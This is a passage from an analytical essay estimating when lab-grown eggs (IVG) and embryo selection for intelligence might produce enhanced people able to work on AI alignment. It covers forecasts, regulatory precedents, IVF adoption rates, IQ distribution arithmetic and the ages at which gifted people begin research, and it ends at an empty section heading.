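- grow the follicles until the eggs inside them are full size;
- take the eggs through the rest of meiosis with the right number of chromosomes;
- make sure that each egg carries the right chemical marks (Goulas (2024) reports that Saitou's group has reproduced the resetting of these marks in human germ cells, but the egg must then acquire new ones);
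- fertilise the eggs and show that the embryos develop as ordinary ones do;
- get the same result with cells from many different people.

One complete attempt to make eggs from stem cells may take most of a year. In Asimov Press' *Making Eggs Without Ovaries*, a researcher who grows ovarian tissue from human stem cells describes feeding the cultures every other day for several months before follicles form. Growing the follicles to full size could take several more months. A laboratory can run thousands of cultures at once, but nobody knows whether an attempt has worked until the end, so researchers must wait that long before they can use the results to improve the next one.

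### What the forecasts refer to

Forecasts for IVG predict different events, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. PET's *Towards the creation of sperm and eggs in the lab* reports Hayashi's estimate for making viable human sperm in a dish, with no patient involved. In HealthDay's report, Shoukhrat Mitalipov, a leader of the Oregon work, estimated when his technique could be tested in people. His co-author Paula Amato, quoted in Observador's *Cientistas avançam no tratamento da infertilidade criando óvulos artificiais* (2025), discussed how long it would take for infertile patients to benefit. In *When will we see the first live birth*, posted on a public forecasting site, emilowk (2021) asked for the date of an actual birth. In *US startup creates human egg cells from stem cells*, Raj (2026) reports comments on clinical trials by Matt Krisiloff, the chief executive of the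 Californian company.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Includes approval? | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Krisiloff | No date; a lot of work before clinical trials | No | Yes |
| June 2026 | 46 people answering emilowk | First IVG birth: March 2032 | Yes | Not known |
| June 2026 | 72 people answering a similar question | First baby from stem-cell eggs or sperm: December 2033 | Yes | Not known |
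| May 2026 | Paterna Biosciences | Sales outside the US in 2029, American approval soon after | Yes | Yes |
| Autumn 2025 | Amato | At least ten years before patients benefit | Yes | University researcher |
| Autumn 2025 | Mitalipov | A decade or more before tests in people | Only approval of trials | University researcher |
| 2025 | Hayashi | About seven years to viable human sperm | No | Collaborates with Krisiloff's company |

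The last column matters most for the 2029 date, because the Utah company was trying to raise $12 million when it gave that date. Its product also isn't IVG from stem cells. Krisiloff had a similar reason to sound optimistic, so his caution is worth taking seriously. When a woman asked him online whether she should hold off on freezing more eggs, he said that freezing was probably still a good idea and that the safety data might never justify trials.

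The public forecasts have no obvious bias, but they aren't precise. Two questions about nearly the same event had medians 21 months apart. For the question with a median of December 2033, the middle half of the probability ran from April 2029 to April 2039. Few people answered, and the June figures predate the announcement of the early eggs. Another question on the same site, about the first baby chosen by polygenic score from at least 50 eggs obtained at one time, is closer to what the proposal needs. Its median was October 2034, so these forecasters expect larger-scale selection soon after the first birth.

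### Earlier forecasts

In 2018 Hayashi guessed that it would take five years to make egg-like cells from human cells, and another 10 to 20 years of testing before doctors and regulators felt safe using them. The first step took eight years if the company's early eggs count, and is still unfinished if only a mature egg does. If his more recent estimate of seven years for viable sperm is too short by the same proportion as eight years to five, the date moves from about 2032 to about 2036. One forecast is weak evidence for such a correction, but it suggests that even the field's leading scientist has underestimated how long the laboratory work takes.

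Companies that set out to make eggs or sperm in the lab may shift their money and talent to something easier to sell, as Gameto did. Martín Varsavsky co-founded Gameto in 2020 to make human eggs from stem cells, but he admits in *La beca que lleva el nombre de mi padre* that the artificial egg never arrived. The company instead learned to make the helper cells of the ovary, which it uses to mature ordinary eggs after collection. That product led a larger firm to agree in 2026 to buy Gameto for up to $1.38 billion.

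The Californian company has kept to its original aim. Michigan Public's *Startup aims to make lab-grown human eggs, transforming options for creating families* (July 2023) showed its chief scientist examining very early germ cells. If the company had got no further by then, it took about three years to get from those cells to follicles.

Public forecasts of the first birth have not moved later. In March 2025, the median forecast for the first IVG birth on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was September 2032. By June 2026, it had moved six months earlier. The median for another Metaculus question, *When will the first human baby from stem cell-derived gametes be born?* (2019), moved from January 2034 to December 2033 over a shorter period. If the technology always stayed ten years away, the first median would have moved later by more than a year over those 15 months.

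### What regulators are likely to ask for

Regulators would probably start with embryo studies, in which researchers would fertilise lab-made eggs, grow the embryos for a week or two, and compare their chromosomes and chemical marks with those of ordinary IVF embryos. Some places forbid such studies. Germany bans research on human embryos. Landecker and Clark cite California as a jurisdiction that prohibits making embryos for research, so the Berkeley company may have to fertilise its first eggs elsewhere.

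Embryo studies can't show whether a child would grow up healthy and fertile, so the next request would be for animal studies. Mice breed quickly, but their eggs have proved much easier to make than human eggs, so monkeys would be more informative. A rhesus macaque pregnancy lasts about five and a half months and the young take around four years to mature, so following the first animals until they had offspring would take about five years. Marmosets mature at about 18 months, so the same study in them would take under two and a half years.

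Those years can't begin until someone makes usable monkey eggs. In the Pennsylvania experiment, the macaque cells stopped developing at the same early stage as the human ones. If regulators require tests in monkeys, researchers will have to work out how to make monkey eggs as well as human ones. They could do much of that work in parallel, but only if someone funds the monkey research before human eggs are ready.

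In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would judge safety, but it currently refuses even to acknowledge projects that modify the germline. IVG's opponents could argue that this policy covers lab-made eggs. Britain would first have to lift its legal ban.

### Two precedents

Britain has already taken one radical fertility technique, mitochondrial donation, from the laboratory to the clinic. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a little DNA of their own, which a child inherits from its mother. If that DNA is faulty, the child can die young. To prevent this, doctors move the main DNA from the mother's egg, or from her newly fertilised egg, into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria.

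Oregon researchers reported healthy monkeys born from a version of mitochondrial donation in 2009. The UK Parliament legalised the technique in 2015, and the regulator issued the first licence in 2017. The regulator had confirmed the first births by 2023, and in 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight children had been born. It therefore took eight years to go from monkeys to a licence, and several more to go from the licence to a baby.

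Britain's expert advisory panel at first wanted monkeys to be born by the method Newcastle would use, but dropped the request because monkey embryos turned out to be a poor guide to human ones. A regulator could make the same decision about IVG.

Mitochondrial donation was in some ways an easier case than IVG, because it used natural eggs and was meant to prevent a fatal disease in a small number of families. IVG would replace the whole development of the egg. But infertility affects about one person in six, so IVG has far more potential patients, and they could put more pressure on politicians.

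Clinics can adopt a new fertility technique quickly when nothing prevents them, as they did with sperm injection. An embryologist injects a single sperm into the egg, which helps men whose sperm can't enter it unaided. A Belgian team announced the first pregnancies in 1992, and clinics around the world adopted the technique within a few years, with little prior testing. Scientists first reported mice born by the method in 1995, after many children had already been born from it.

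IVG is unlikely to spread as easily as sperm injection did. Sperm injection needed no new law, used eggs and sperm from the body, and worked well from the start, so clinics could point to happy patients. If lab-made eggs behave in women as they do in mice, the first IVG patients will have a long series of miscarriages.

But the first birth needs only one willing clinic. The first child from the form of mitochondrial donation that Britain was debating was born in April 2016, before Britain had licensed any clinic to perform it. A New York clinic moved the DNA from the mother's egg to a donor's and made the embryo, then sent it to Mexico for transfer to the mother's womb. Gameto took a similar path with its helper cells. Its first baby was born in Peru in December 2024, a month before the FDA cleared its large clinical trial. Neither case involved a lab-made egg, but they show that a permissive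 country can save years. In mitochondrial donation, the 2016 birth came up to seven years before the first British birth confirmed by the regulator.

Opening a clinic abroad shortens only the wait for legal permission. The clinic still needs lab-made eggs that work, and a company has good reason not to risk the birth of a sick child in a poor country if it hopes to sell in richer ones later.

### Three dates for the first birth

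The forecast of a first birth in March 2032 already includes the time needed for any approval the birth requires. Adding ten years, because mitochondrial donation took that long from law to published births, would give 2042 but count approval twice. Approval time needs to be added only to forecasts of a laboratory result, such as Hayashi's estimate for viable sperm.

The estimates below add up the time needed for each step, and public forecasts serve only as a check. The estimates are for the birth of a child from an egg made from stem cells in a laboratory, because such eggs would increase the supply of embryos. A birth from lab-made sperm or from the Oregon method could come sooner. Each row allows about a year for treatment and pregnancy, and all three assume that AI doesn't greatly speed up the biology.

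| | Usable human eggs | Testing and permission | First birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2028 | 2 years | 2031 |
| Middle | 2030 | 4 years | 2035 |
| Late | 2033 | 11 years | 2045 |

A birth in 2031 would require nearly everything to go right. The early eggs would have to grow as readily as those from donated tissue did, and have normal chromosomes once mature. A clinic in a permissive country would then have to accept two years of embryo studies and mouse data instead of monkey data. The public forecasters give a one in four chance of a birth before late April 2029, which would require a pregnancy by the summer of 2028. That looks too early for eggs from stem cells, although their question also covers sperm.

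The middle date, 2035, assumes that the remaining laboratory steps take three to four years, slightly longer than the company seems to have needed for the previous steps. It also assumes four years of testing, which allows thorough embryo studies and one generation of marmosets, if somebody has worked out how to make marmoset eggs by then. The first birth would probably still happen in a country with light regulation. This date is one to three years later than the public medians. It is at the early end of what the Oregon researchers expect for their own method, which needs donated eggs but has already produced embryos.

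In the late case, growing the eggs proves as hard as starting them was, and usable ones arrive in 2033. No reputable clinic will go ahead until macaques born from lab-made eggs have grown up and bred, which takes five years. Politicians then take another six years to change the law and license a clinic, as long as Britain took to get from the first monkeys to legalisation. The first child is born in 2045. It could be even later. In March 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that no child would be born from human IVG before 2050.

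## How many enhanced children would be born, and how fast?

The first birth would show that the method can work, but clinics could then take decades to produce enough enhanced children to affect AI risk as adults. Ordinary IVF is the best comparison, because it also started with a single baby, and clinics then had to train doctors and find patients.

### How fast IVF grew

IVF started slowly. Four years after the first IVF birth in 1978, only nine groups of doctors worldwide had reported a live baby, according to *The Evolving Concept of Poor-Prognosis for Women Undertaking IVF*. Natalie Brown, the younger sister of the first IVF baby, was born in 1982 and was only the fortieth IVF baby, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Happy birthday IVF*.

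Growth then became very fast. Total births worldwide rose from about 90,000 by 1990 to 900,000 by 2000 and 5 million by 2013, according to Medical Xpress' *Births from fertility treatments hit 5 million mark, report finds* (2013). Adamson, Creighton and colleagues (2025) later made a fuller estimate in *How many infants have been born*, which Lyne (2025), in *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million*, reports as 10 to 13 million births by 2018. Lyne also gives 13 to 17 million by 2024, using preliminary data. The older totals were probably too low, because going from 5 million in 2013 to 10 million in 2018 would have taken a million births a year, more than clinics manage even now.

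IVF took about 5 years to produce 100 babies, 9 years to produce 10,000 and 23 years to produce a million, based on interpolation between these totals. The millionth baby may have been born a year or two sooner if the older totals are too low.

*Altering The Primal Environment* reports that US births from IVF and related treatments rose from 5,194 in 1990 to more than 60,000 in 2009. They reached 100,158 in 2024, according to the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) announcement *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026). Lyne reports one such birth every 35 seconds worldwide, or about 900,000 a year, though the same article's totals since 2018 suggest somewhat fewer.

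Public opinion didn't hold IVF back for long. Most Americans objected to it in a 1969 poll, but more than 60 per cent supported it a month after the first birth, according to BioEdge (2025). The main obstacle in the first few years was that hardly any doctors could make it work.

The number of clinics later stopped limiting births. *The Potential Use of Intrauterine Insemination as a Basic Option for Infertility* counts 385 American programmes in 2001. Morantz and Torrey (2005), in *Practice Guideline Briefs*, put births that year at more than 40,000. In 2024, 364 clinics reported data, although that count covers only members of a single professional society. Births per clinic rose from a little over 100 in 2001 to about 275 in 2024.

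Price has been a more lasting limit. The median American cycle cost $9,226 in 2001, and because most cycles fail, the cost per delivery was $56,419. A single cycle can now cost as much as $50,000, according to Scientific American's *Can AI help improve the chances of a successful IVF pregnancy?* Use therefore depends heavily on who pays. Israel, where the state funds IVF generously, provided 3,260 cycles per million people in the early 2000s, while Latin American countries tended to provide fewer than 100, according to figures reported by the Progress Educational Trust. Australia also funds treatment, and 1 in 16 babies there now comes from IVF, compared with 2.6 per cent in the United States in 2023, according to ASRM's *US IVF usage increases in 2023, leads to over 95,000 babies born* (2025).

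### From the first IVG birth to a million

IVG would start with advantages that IVF lacked, because clinics already know how to fertilise eggs, freeze embryos and transfer them, and a central laboratory could grow eggs for many clinics. If the eggs worked well, IVG might spread almost as fast as sperm injection did in the 1990s. But eggs that take most of a year to grow will be expensive at first, and doctors will want to know whether the first children are healthy before treating thousands more.

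The estimates below cover both possibilities. In the slow case, clinics treat only a few dozen families until the oldest children start school, and growth then follows the same path as IVF's, delayed by five years.

| Total births | IVF, years after first birth | IVG, fast case | IVG, slow case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| 1 million | 23 | 13 | 28 |

In the fast case, IVG would have to produce about 250,000 babies a year by year 13 to reach a total of one million. That is more than a quarter of the babies now born each year through IVF worldwide.

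If the first birth comes in 2035, the middle date estimated earlier, and births then grow at IVF's pace, 100 children would be born by 2040, 10,000 by 2044 and a million by 2058. Births would reach the same totals by 2037, 2040 and 2048 in the fast case, and by 2045, 2049 and 2063 in the slow case. All these dates would be four years earlier if the first birth came in 2031, and ten years later if it came in 2045.

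### How many parents would select for intelligence

Only a small fraction of these children might be enhanced. Some parents will use a lab-made egg and take whichever healthy embryo the clinic recommends. Others will ask for polygenic scores but use them only to avoid disease. Only children whose parents give weight to cognitive ability when choosing an embryo count towards N.

The first users would mostly be people who can't otherwise have genetic children, such as women whose ovaries have failed, men who make no sperm, and same-sex couples. Women in their forties would be another large group, since Lyne gives a live birth rate of only 10 per cent per IVF cycle at 42. Above all, these patients want a child of their own. In the early years they may also have few embryos to choose from, and a couple with two healthy embryos will probably want to keep both.

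Surveys suggest that a large minority would select for cognitive ability if it were free. *Public views on polygenic screening of embryos* (2023) describes a survey that asked Americans to imagine they were already having IVF and that screening was free, safe and would raise their chance of having a child who attended a top-100 college from 3 to 5 per cent. Of 6,823 people, 38 per cent said they were more likely than not to use it, according to *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a review of such surveys. Willingness was higher among people under 35 and the better educated.

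Other surveys show that approval depends heavily on what the screening is for. Furrer, Barlevy and colleagues (2024), in *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening*, found that 72 to 77 per cent approved of it for health conditions but only 30 to 36 per cent for other traits. Awad, Colombatto and colleagues, in *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, found more support for testing for non-medical traits, with over half of their American sample in favour.

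Politics could also affect how many enhanced children are born. The Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC 2025), a conservative think tank that wants Congress to ban or regulate embryo screening, commissioned a survey of 1,100 Americans. Most Trump voters thought selecting for intelligence should be illegal, according to The Federalist's *4 in 5 Americans Are Concerned About Silicon Valley's Unregulated Embryo Screening* (2025). Only 21 per cent of Trump voters would use screening themselves even for disease, compared with 45 per cent of Harris voters.

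All these answers are hypothetical, and people's opinions seem loosely held. When Furrer and colleagues presented the possible drawbacks at the start of the survey instead of the end, fewer people approved and more were unsure. Awad and colleagues warn that people may not choose embryos the way they say they would.

Actual use is far lower than the surveys suggest. By May 2026 the American companies said they had scored embryos for hundreds of prospective parents and that dozens, possibly hundreds, of babies had been born as a result, according to Michigan Public's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026). Even 300 births in a single year would be 0.3 per cent of American IVF births. The founder of one company, Nucleus Genomics, told CBS News that it had helped thousands of families, but Nucleus has also sold genetic tests to adults, so many of those families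 may not have had embryos scored.

Not all of these parents selected for intelligence. One company, Orchid Health, calculates only health risks. Michigan Public describes two customers' reasons in the most detail. One mainly wanted to avoid passing on his type 1 diabetes, and the other was mostly worried about Alzheimer's disease but also wanted the smartest children possible. If parents gave equal weight to intelligence and an unrelated health score, a gain of 10 IQ points from selecting for intelligence alone would fall to about 7.

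Price and medical advice currently discourage customers. Screening costs up to $50,000 on top of IVF, according to Michigan Public. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that ASRM's committees concluded in December 2025 that doctors should not yet use polygenic screening. It also reports that Nucleus advertises a difference of 14 IQ points among ten embryos. That is the gap between the best and the worst, and the gain over an average embryo is about half as large. An advertising watchdog has recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can tell which embryo will be the smartest, but Nucleus said it would appeal.

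If 38 per cent of IVG births were selected for cognitive ability, clinics would need about 26,000 IVG births to produce 10,000 selected children. If only 1 per cent were, they would need a million. If IVG grew at IVF's pace, it would reach 26,000 births about 10 years after the first birth and a million after about 23.

IVG could well increase uptake, because a larger gain without the injections and surgery might attract fertile couples. In the survey by Furrer and colleagues, 30 per cent of people said they would consider having IVF just to get screening, according to Harvard Medical School. People who would consider it may not go through with it, but if 3 per cent of American parents used IVG to get screening, they would have about 110,000 children a year, more than are born through IVF in the country today.

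### How many exceptionally able people this would add

Suppose that selection raises the average IQ of 10,000 children from 100 to 110 and leaves the standard deviation at 15. That is about the gain from choosing among 100 embryos at the conventional direct effect of 0.4. An IQ of 145 was three standard deviations above the average, and is now only 2.33 above it:

(145 − 110) / 15 = 2.33

On a bell curve, the share of people with an IQ above 145 rises from about 0.13 per cent to about 1 per cent. Ten thousand births a year would then yield about 98 people above that level instead of 13.

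The modest rise in the average multiplies the number of these children above 145 by seven, but that adds only about 85 people a year. The same idealised curve already puts about 175,000 of the world's roughly 130 million annual births above 145, so selection would add about one person for every 2,000 already there. The number who get to use such ability is lower than 175,000, because many of them grow up poor.

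The number above 145 depends heavily on who the parents are. If they were well above average, so that their children would average 110 without selection and 120 with it, the number would be 478 instead of 98. Selection also removes some of the differences among the children. Choosing the best of 100 embryos at a direct effect of 0.4 would reduce the standard deviation to about 14.5, which would lower the original 98 to 79. Both changes are small compared with 175,000.

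About 2 million children a year would need the 10-point gain to raise the number born worldwide each year with an IQ above 145 by a tenth. That is more than twice the number born from IVF each year today. Doubling the number above 145 would require selecting about one baby in six worldwide for intelligence. Single-round selection therefore matters for the world's supply of talent only if a large share of the world's parents use it.

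Larger gains from iterated selection would put many more people above each level. The table gives the number per 10,000 births, again with a standard deviation of 15. The last row is for the whole world without selection.

| | Above 145 | Above 160 | Above 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average 100 | 13 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Average 110 | 98 | 4 | 0.07 |
| Average 130 | 1,587 | 228 | 13 |
| Average 160 | 8,413 | 5,000 | 1,587 |
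| All 130 million births | 175,000 | 4,100 | 37 |

If their average IQ were 130, ten thousand enhanced children born in one year would add less than 1 per cent to the number of people born worldwide that year with IQs above 145, but about a third to the number above 175. If their average were 160, they would include more than 40 times as many people above 175 as all other births that year. Iterated selection could therefore produce many more people above 175, who are now almost absent, while single-round selection can't do this at any realistic scale.

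The figures in the right-hand column are the least reliable. Too few people score near 175 for test makers to calibrate tests at that level, and real populations may not follow a bell curve that far from the average. An average of 160 also depends on polygenic scores still predicting IQ at that level.

Iterated selection may also attract few of IVG's first patients, because they want a genetic child and would get one only distantly related to them. People who already accept donors may be more interested. According to the HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024 trends and figures*, 1 in 5 births from British fertility treatment involved donor eggs, sperm or embryos. That share overstates the market, because most people who use a donor egg or donor sperm have a child who is genetically related to one parent.

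### How many would be enough

Suppose that the strategy needs 100 alignment researchers with an IQ above 145 and that, as an illustration, 1 per cent of people at that level choose the field. There would then have to be 10,000 enhanced people above 145. If children selected for intelligence had an average IQ of 110, it would take about a million of them to produce that many. If 38 per cent of IVG parents select for intelligence, that means about 2.7 million IVG births, a number IVF took nearly 30 years to reach. With an average of 130, about 63,000 selected children would be enough, and with an average of 160, about 12,000.

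Even without selection, 10,000 people with IQs above 145 are born about every three weeks. If alignment research needs 100 people at that level, the problem is mostly that too few of them choose to work on it. The case for enhancement is stronger if the research needs people who are much rarer than that.

Some supporters do think so, and for them N might be ten or fewer. Benson-Tilsen's worry about wisdom and persistence suggests a larger N. Suppose a useful researcher had to be in the top tenth for both persistence and creativity, and these traits were unrelated to each other and to IQ. Then only about one of the 98 people in each year's births with an IQ above 145 would qualify, and that person might choose to work in another field, such as medicine.

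The disagreement is easier to see with a little probability. Suppose each enhanced researcher has a chance p of making the decisive contribution, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of N succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

An even chance of success takes 69 researchers if p is 1 in 100, and about 6,900 if p is 1 in 10,000. Nobody has a good way to tell which value is closer to the truth. Hundreds of people have worked on alignment for years without solving it, which suggests that p is small for researchers of ordinary professional ability. This is much weaker evidence about people with an IQ of 175, since hardly any exist and perhaps none has worked on the problem.

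The formula also assumes that the researchers' chances of success are independent, which may not be true. If solving alignment depended on a single insight, and everyone trained in the field shared the same blind spot, the hundredth researcher would add very little. If it required a lot of careful engineering and testing, a thousand competent people might do more than ten brilliant ones, and N would depend on how well they worked together. Someone confident that N is small must believe both that individual insight can solve alignment and that the insight is just beyond the ability of people alive today. Either could be true, but there is little evidence for either.

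## At what age could enhanced people contribute to research?

People who discuss the proposal often allow about two decades between an enhanced child's birth and useful research. That is possible, since some gifted people publish a paper in their teens, but even very able scientists usually finish a doctorate in their middle to late twenties. Those who make a great discovery tend to do so at around 40, which may be a better estimate if enhanced people are supposed to solve problems that no one else has been able to solve.

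### Very gifted children as adults

The most useful evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Julian Stanley started at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. The researchers looked for children under 13 who did exceptionally well on the SAT, a college entrance exam that most Americans take at about 17, and then followed them for decades. The most able group consisted of 320 children in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning.

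*Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) surveyed this group at about age 23. By then 93 per cent had a bachelor's degree, 31 per cent a master's and 12 per cent a doctorate. Many of the doctorates were in law or medicine, and only 23 people (7 per cent) had a PhD.

Kell, Lubinski and Benbow (2013), in *Who Rises to the Top?*, followed up the same 320 people. By their early thirties, 44 per cent had doctorates, compared with about 2 per cent of the general population. By 38, 49 of them held patents and at most 59 had published a scientific paper, including nine in computer science and nine in mathematics. Makel et al. (2016), in *When lightning strikes twice*, found that a separate group of 259 equally gifted children did about as well, with 37 per cent earning doctorates by 40. Exceptional ability therefore made a research career far more likely, but few of these people had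 a doctorate at 23 and most never became scientists.

Lubinski and colleagues estimated the group's average IQ at 186, which is much too high if IQ measures rarity on a bell curve. On their scale, about one person in 26 million would score 186 or higher, and the United States had too few twelve-year-olds for 320 of them to score that high. The top 1 in 10,000 starts at an IQ of about 156 and averages about 159.

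### Skipping years of school

Nearly all of the 320 had sped up their education in some way. About half had skipped a grade, and 19 per cent had entered college early. Most were satisfied with this, and most of the rest wished they had gone faster. On average, they thought it hadn't affected their social lives.

*When Less Is More* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2012) compared 363 people who skipped at least one grade after joining the study with 657 who didn't, but who were of the same sex and had similar test scores, interests and family backgrounds. The median age at earning a PhD in science, technology, engineering or mathematics was 26.2 for the skippers and 27.8 for the others. The median age at publishing a first scientific paper was 25.6 for the skippers and 27.1 for the others.

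The saving depended heavily on which children the researchers compared:

| Lowest ability level for entry | First paper, skipped a grade | First paper, didn't skip |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 per cent, tested 1972–74 | 25.2 years | 28.0 years |
| Top 0.5 per cent, tested 1976–79 | 25.5 years | 27.2 years |
| Top 0.01 per cent, tested 1980–83 | 25.8 years | 26.1 years |

Among children who didn't skip a grade, those in the later groups started publishing earlier, probably because more of them could take college courses at school or speed up in other ways. For those who did skip, the median starting age was 25 or 26 in every group, even one whose entry standard was a hundred times more selective. Each median comes from fewer than 50 people, so small differences mean little. Still, if greater ability alone led people to start research much earlier, there should be some sign of it in these medians.

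Higher ability does seem to change how many people succeed. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, followed 1,586 people who had scored in the top 1 per cent at age 13. Even among people with the same level of degree, higher scorers were more likely to have a patent or a scientific paper decades later.

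### When scientists do their most important work

Enhanced people would need to do more than publish a first paper to change the course of AI. In *Age and Great Invention*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) collected the ages at which 547 people who won Nobel Prizes between 1901 and 2003, and 286 inventors from histories of technology, made their main contributions. Nobody in either group made a great contribution before 19, and only 7 per cent did so by 26. About 42 per cent of the contributions came in people's thirties, 30 per cent in their forties and 14 per cent after 50.

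The average age at which great innovators made their major contributions rose by about six years over the twentieth century. Part of the rise came from an ageing population, but Jones estimated that innovators also began productive work later, at about 23 in 1900 and 31 in 2000, and that their most productive age rose from about 30 to nearly 40. More recently, *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates* gave similar average ages for prize-winning papers: 37.9 in physics, 41.0 in chemistry and 41.6 in medicine.

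Jones's explanation is that each generation has more to learn before it reaches the edge of what is known. The world wars provide a test of this. Future laureates who were between their first degree and their doctorate when a war began finished the doctorate about two years late. Those interrupted by the Second World War also did their great work two to three years late, but the First World War had little such effect. Even future laureates apparently had to make up the training they had missed.

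These people were presumably very able already, yet the growing burden of knowledge still delayed their start. That makes the delay more worrying for the proposal, but we can't tell from the data whether people much abler than Nobel laureates would also start later.

### Do bright children's brains mature faster?

*Intellectual ability and cortical development in children and adolescents* (2006) reported that the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, kept thickening for longer in more intelligent children and then thinned vigorously. Development peaked four years later in the children with the highest IQs than in average children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brain Development Rate Linked to IQ*. This evidence doesn't support the idea that more able children's brains develop faster.

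A much larger study, *Cognitive ability in childhood predicts adolescent structural and functional brain development* (Thomson, Shaw and Rakesh, 2026), has not confirmed the link with thickness. It analysed repeated brain scans of 10,495 American children and found no relationship between early ability and how cortical thickness changed. Brain volume fell slightly faster in children who did well on tests of memory, attention and mental speed, but the difference between high-scoring and average children was only about 1 per cent, and it disappeared once the model allowed for curved growth paths. *Structural brain correlates of non‐verbal cognitive ability in 5‐year‐old children* says that the cortex may reach its greatest thickness before the age of two, which is hard to reconcile with the 2006 account.

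Reaching milestones early isn't a reliable sign of a better brain either. *Genome-wide association meta-analysis of age at onset of walking*, a study of 70,560 infants, found that genetic variants associated with walking later were also associated with a more folded brain and less ADHD.

Bright children learn faster. Before turning 13, the 320 children in the most able group outscored most 17-year-olds on a reasoning test. An enhanced teenager might therefore know as much mathematics as a graduate student but otherwise be no more mature than their peers.

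### What could shorten the wait

Better teaching is the most obvious way to lower the age at which people start research. AI tutors could let children move through school at their own pace, but nobody has yet grown up with one, so there is no data on how many years they save. If tutoring and early university entry together saved five years, someone who would have finished a doctorate at 27 would finish at 22.

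People might not take the saving as an earlier start, however. Jones models a researcher who chooses how long to train so as to get as much done as possible over a lifetime:

lifetime output = f(E) × ∫ g(a) da, from a = E to a = T

Training ends at age E and life ends at age T. The value of the training is f(E), and g(a) is everything else that makes someone productive at age a, such as health and natural ability. Another year of training makes each later year more productive but leaves fewer of them.

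An enhanced person who learns twice as fast could start research sooner if the field has a fixed amount that everyone must master before contributing. But if productivity keeps rising as a fixed power of knowledge, learning twice as fast multiplies productivity by the same factor however long training lasts, so the best age to stop training doesn't change. The enhanced person should then study for as long as anyone else and end up knowing far more. The steady age of 25 or 26 among grade skippers would fit this case, although fixed university timetables could produce the same result.

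The age at which researchers make major contributions also depends on the field. Physicists made their great discoveries at unusually young ages in the 1920s, when quantum mechanics made much of the older theory less relevant. Einstein and Dirac both did major work at 26. According to the Kellogg School of Management (2011), the share of great contributions to physics that were theoretical peaked in 1933, which may also have helped young physicists.

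Alignment now looks somewhat like physics did then. The field is young, much of it is theoretical, and newcomers can have good ideas without a doctorate or mastery of a long-established body of theory. But it may become harder to enter. A child born in 2035 would turn 20 in 2055, and by then alignment researchers could have produced three more decades of work to learn.

### What could lengthen it

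Jones also treats training time as the distance to the edge of a field multiplied by how broadly a person studies. Most researchers cope with the growing distance by specialising and working in teams. Enhanced people could do the same, but supporters hope they will see connections and blind spots that specialists miss. It takes longer to gain a working knowledge of machine learning, mathematics and philosophy than of only one of them. An enhanced person who moves from biology to AI at 30 would also have to repeat some of the training.

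Influence takes longer still, so being right at 25 may not be enough if enhanced people have to persuade companies or governments to act. By 38, the people Kell and colleagues followed included a chief technology officer and vice-presidents of large companies. In two groups from the same long-running study, 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university about four decades after being tested, according to the abstract quoted in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015). Nobel laureates have waited an average of 17 years for the prize after doing the work. But other scientists often recognise good work much sooner, and an older colleague can promote a young person's idea, so influence need not take decades.

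### Would enhanced people follow the same timetable?

Most people enhanced by single-round selection wouldn't resemble the 320. If their average IQ were 110, only about 11 in 10,000 would reach 156, the threshold for the top 1 in 10,000 today. The rest would mostly go through education at the usual speed. About 430 in 10,000 would reach 156 if the average were 130, and about 6,100 in 10,000 would if it were 160.

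Those who did reach it might also be less precocious than the children in the study. A test at age 12 picks out some early developers whose advantage later shrinks, whereas embryo selection would pick out DNA associated with ability as usually measured in adults. In the British twin study, the score predicted ability slightly better in adulthood than in childhood. If that difference is real, enhanced people may stand out more at 30 than at 12.

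Studies of the gifted are only a starting point for estimating when people selected far beyond the current range could contribute to research. Such people might learn so quickly that the ordinary timetable wouldn't apply, especially if there were enough of them to justify their own schools. They might also have health problems that slow them down. Nobody can observe either outcome in advance, because no comparable group exists.

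### The first few contributors and the rest

A few enhanced people would probably do useful work long before most of their generation. Suppose a group eventually makes 100 major contributions, distributed by age as in Jones's data. About 7 would come by age 26, 14 by age 30 and 56 by age 40. If one breakthrough is enough, the first may matter more than all the others, but if progress depends on many people building on each other's work, the group would have achieved little by 30.

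The small number of children born through the first clinics would also limit the chance of a prodigy among them. If 1 in 100 enhanced people did important work by age 20, the chance of at least one among the first 100 births would be about 63 per cent. If only 1 in 1,000 did, the chance would be about 10 per cent.

The estimates below give the maturation delay, which is the number of years to add between birth and research.

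| | Maturation delay | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 years | A few prodigies are enough, and they receive excellent teaching |
| Middle | 27 years | Enhanced people need a doctorate or similar training and some research experience |
| Late | 38 years | They need to make a major discovery or gain substantial influence |

An early figure of 18 would be too optimistic even for most prodigies, since nobody in Jones's data made a great contribution before 19. The middle figure is close to the age at which gifted people who didn't skip a grade finished their doctorates. It leaves little room for delays, but faster teaching could offset some of them. The late figure is about the average age for prize-winning work in physics and slightly below the averages in chemistry and medicine.

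Hardly any enhanced people would be ready to contribute at 20, so adding the early delay to the date by which N enhanced children have been born doesn't give the date by which N can contribute. If the strategy requires ten productive researchers and 1 enhanced person in 100 is productive by 20, then 1,000 enhanced children must be born first. Waiting until the children are 27 would require fewer births but add seven years to the delay.

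## Would enhanced adults arrive before transformative AI?

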